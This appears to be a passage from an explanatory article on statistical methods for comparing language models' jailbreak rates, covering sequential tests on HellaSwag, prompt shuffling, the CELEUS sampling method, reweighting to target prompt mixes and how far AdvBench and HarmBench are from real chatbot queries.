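Dubey and Huo tried this test on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark in which a model picks the best ending for a short description. They compared GPT-Neo 1.3B with GPT-Neo 125M, and GPT-2 large with GPT-2 medium. They divided the questions by activity, such as pets or finance, and used the ten groups, or strata, with at least 160 questions. These ranged from 161 to 2,627 questions. They shuffled each group and scored both models on its first 161 questions.

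In each group, Dubey and Huo tested whether the larger model would answer more questions correctly over the whole group, limiting the risk of any false win among the ten groups to 5%. The larger GPT-Neo model won in all ten groups and the larger GPT-2 model in nine. The exception was family life, where GPT-2 large answered 76 questions correctly and GPT-2 medium answered 65, the narrowest gap in the 20 comparisons. They call that result inconclusive because 819 questions in the group remained.

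The last decision came after 73 questions per group for GPT-Neo and 141 for GPT-2. The group on youth has 161 questions, so by the end the models had answered them all, and anyone could see without a test which had done better.

The number of decisions depended heavily on the stake η, which Dubey and Huo had fixed at 0.25 in advance. The test would have decided only two of the ten GPT-2 groups with η at 0.10, and all ten with η at 0.50.

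These were fairly easy comparisons between old, small models. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and GPT-Neo from 2021, and the largest of the four has about 1.3 billion parameters. The larger models led by an average of 23 points for GPT-Neo and 9 for GPT-2, so the results are little help in estimating how many prompts the test would need to compare two current models whose jailbreak rates differ by a point or two. Multiple-choice scoring also avoids random responses. An evaluator who collects one random response per prompt can still use the test, but its guarantee then covers the result she would get from running the whole list of prompts once.

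### File order and extra prompts

The guarantee depends on shuffling the prompts. Suppose the last four prompts in the ten-prompt example all jailbreak only B. Each model then has four jailbreaks, so B is no safer on this list. If the file lists the prompts in that order, an evaluator who follows it will see E pass 20 after six prompts and wrongly declare B safer every time. If she shuffles first, this error occurs in at most 5% of shuffles.

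File order can also waste prompts even when it doesn't produce a false win. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out that if a file starts with many easy questions, the interval for the average over the whole list may shrink slowly. The evaluator can avoid both problems by shuffling the list before she sees any results. If she also keeps the random seed, others can check the order.

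Adding prompts after the list has run out causes a different problem. If she runs all 500 prompts and then writes 100 more, the target changes to the rate on a list of 600. She can't reuse her earlier bets, because each depended on the number of prompts remaining on the original list. If the list in the small example had contained 20 prompts, the same six results would have given an E of 8.3 instead of 40.5. The new prompts also weren't in the original shuffle, so they had no chance of coming first.

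She could shuffle the new prompts separately and test them as their own list. If her target is the super-population, an always-valid test for fresh draws lets her add prompts freely, as long as they come from the same source as the old ones.

### Choosing which prompts to score

Picking each remaining prompt with equal probability is simple but not always efficient. If the evaluator can predict most results, she learns more by checking the prompts whose results she is least sure of. She can do this without biasing her estimate if she picks prompts at random with known probabilities and corrects for those probabilities.

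*CELEUS* does this with a second, smaller model, called a surrogate, which supplies a predicted result for every prompt. If the evaluator picks a prompt with probability q from a list of N, her new estimate of the rate on the list is

(known results + predictions for the rest)/N + (result − prediction)/(N × q).

For example, suppose the predictions for 500 prompts add up to 50 jailbreaks, or 10%. She picks a prompt with probability q = 1/250, twice its share under equal sampling. Its predicted chance of a jailbreak was 0.3, but it jailbreaks the model, so the error is 0.7. Dividing that error by 500 × 1/250 = 2 gives 0.35, which raises the estimate by 35 points to 45%. A single estimate like this is very noisy, but such estimates are right on average because dividing by q corrects for picking uncertain prompts more often. The method bets on a series of these estimates to produce an interval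 that is valid at every step. Poor predictions make the interval wider but not invalid. The method also gives every remaining prompt a minimum chance of selection, since a very small q would make the correction very large.

The paper tested the method on three collections of about 68,000 to 128,000 questions, stopping when the interval for one model's error rate was 5 points wide. The method needed between 3,156 and 5,840 scored answers, 54% to 62% fewer than a standard always-valid method. A version of *CELEUS* that picked questions at random and made no predictions already needed 37% to 46% fewer than the standard method, so most of the saving didn't come from predictions or from how questions were selected.

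The experiment closest to safety testing measured the toxicity of a model's continuations of 99,442 prompts. There the method needed 529 scores instead of about 746, or 29% fewer. Even this reduction may be overstated, because the researchers had tuned one setting on the same prompts.

These savings are in the number of answers scored, not the number of model runs. In the three main experiments, the selection rule used the tested model's output on every question, so the evaluator would have to run the model on all of them anyway. The method therefore suits an evaluator who has already collected all the responses and wants to pay people to mark as few of them as possible. It estimates one model's rate at a time, but its mathematics works for any bounded score, so an evaluator could probably apply it to the prompt-by-prompt difference between two models.

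When results guide the selection without a suitable correction, confidence intervals can miss the true rate too often. In a simulation designed to expose the problem, an earlier method, Cer-Eval, used the same answers to group the questions and to calculate its intervals. Its 95% intervals missed the true rate 16% of the time, compared with 2% for *CELEUS*.

Hsu and Shekhar take their predictions from earlier models' records on the same questions. Their most ambitious rule picks questions to exclude both ends of the current interval as quickly as possible. They tested it on simulated models with 500 questions and report that it did not reduce the number of questions needed overall. No rule was best in every setting, and picking questions at random often worked as well or better. One reason is that when a rule gives some questions a tiny probability, the evaluator has to bet cautiously in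 case one of them is drawn and carries a huge weight.

Their rules can also pick the same question twice, which wastes effort on a short list if the model always gives the same answer. The underlying theory is valid, but the program they ran tests only a grid of possible rates, a shortcut that Hsu and Shekhar warn is not valid in general. The experiments in *CELEUS* also used a grid. That paper describes a more cautious calculation that keeps the guarantee, but reports no experiments with it.

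### From the list to other prompts

*CELEUS* also gives an interval for the super-population, by widening the interval for the list. It splits the 5% risk of error equally between the two steps. For yes-or-no results, the second step adds

√(ln(2/0.025)/(2N))

to each side, where N is the length of the whole list. With 100,000 prompts this is about 0.5 points. With 500 it is 6.6 points, so the interval would be about 13 points wide even if the evaluator had scored every prompt. She could never reach a width of 5 points with fewer than about 3,500 prompts on the list. The formula is cautious because it has to work for any rate, and an ordinary interval for a 10% rate on 500 prompts extends only 2.6 points either side. But scoring more of the same list doesn't reduce the correction, and a longer list does.

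The correction also assumes that the prompts were drawn independently from the population and that this happened after the developer had finished the model. A curated public benchmark usually fails the first condition, and may fail the second if the developer trained the model on it.

Sometimes the evaluator knows the list has the wrong mix of prompts. Suppose the 500 prompts in the running example are half about weapons and half about fraud. On the weapons prompts A has 45 jailbreaks and B has 15, so B's rate is 12 points lower. On the fraud prompts A has 15 and B has 25, so B's rate is 4 points higher. Over the whole list, B's rate is 4 points lower. But if only 10% of real harmful requests concern weapons and the rest concern fraud, A's rate minus B's becomes 0.1 × 12 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.4 points, and A is safer.

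*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) distinguishes the mix of prompts an evaluator wants to describe from the mix she samples. The simplest approach is to draw prompts in the target proportions. Otherwise, she can weight each result by its category's target share divided by its sampling share, here 0.2 for weapons and 1.8 for fraud. A single always-valid test on the weighted results then applies to the target mix. If she might change the target mix later, she needs a separate interval for each category, which requires many more prompts. In Hait's simplified case with equal categories, the number of prompts needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of categories.

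Reweighting works only for kinds of prompt the benchmark contains. Kaur notes that, without an assumption linking the benchmark to real use, even a perfect score puts no upper limit on how often a model will cause harm once released. All the failures could come from prompts unlike any the evaluator tried.

Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, to see how much the benchmarks differ from real use. One similarity measure compared the words in the prompts, and the other used a neural network to compare their meaning. The average similarity between prompts within the benchmarks was 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second, while the average between benchmark prompts and real queries was about 0.06 on both. Kaur concludes that the two benchmarks cover a narrow, partly overlapping range of prompts.

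That is good evidence that AdvBench and HarmBench don't represent ordinary use, but neither was meant to. Most people who use a chatbot aren't trying to jailbreak it, so, as Kaur acknowledges, the benchmarks could be far from ordinary queries and still close to real attacks. A difference in wording also doesn't show that the gap between two models would change. To find out, an evaluator would have to test both models on prompts from real attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of these and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.
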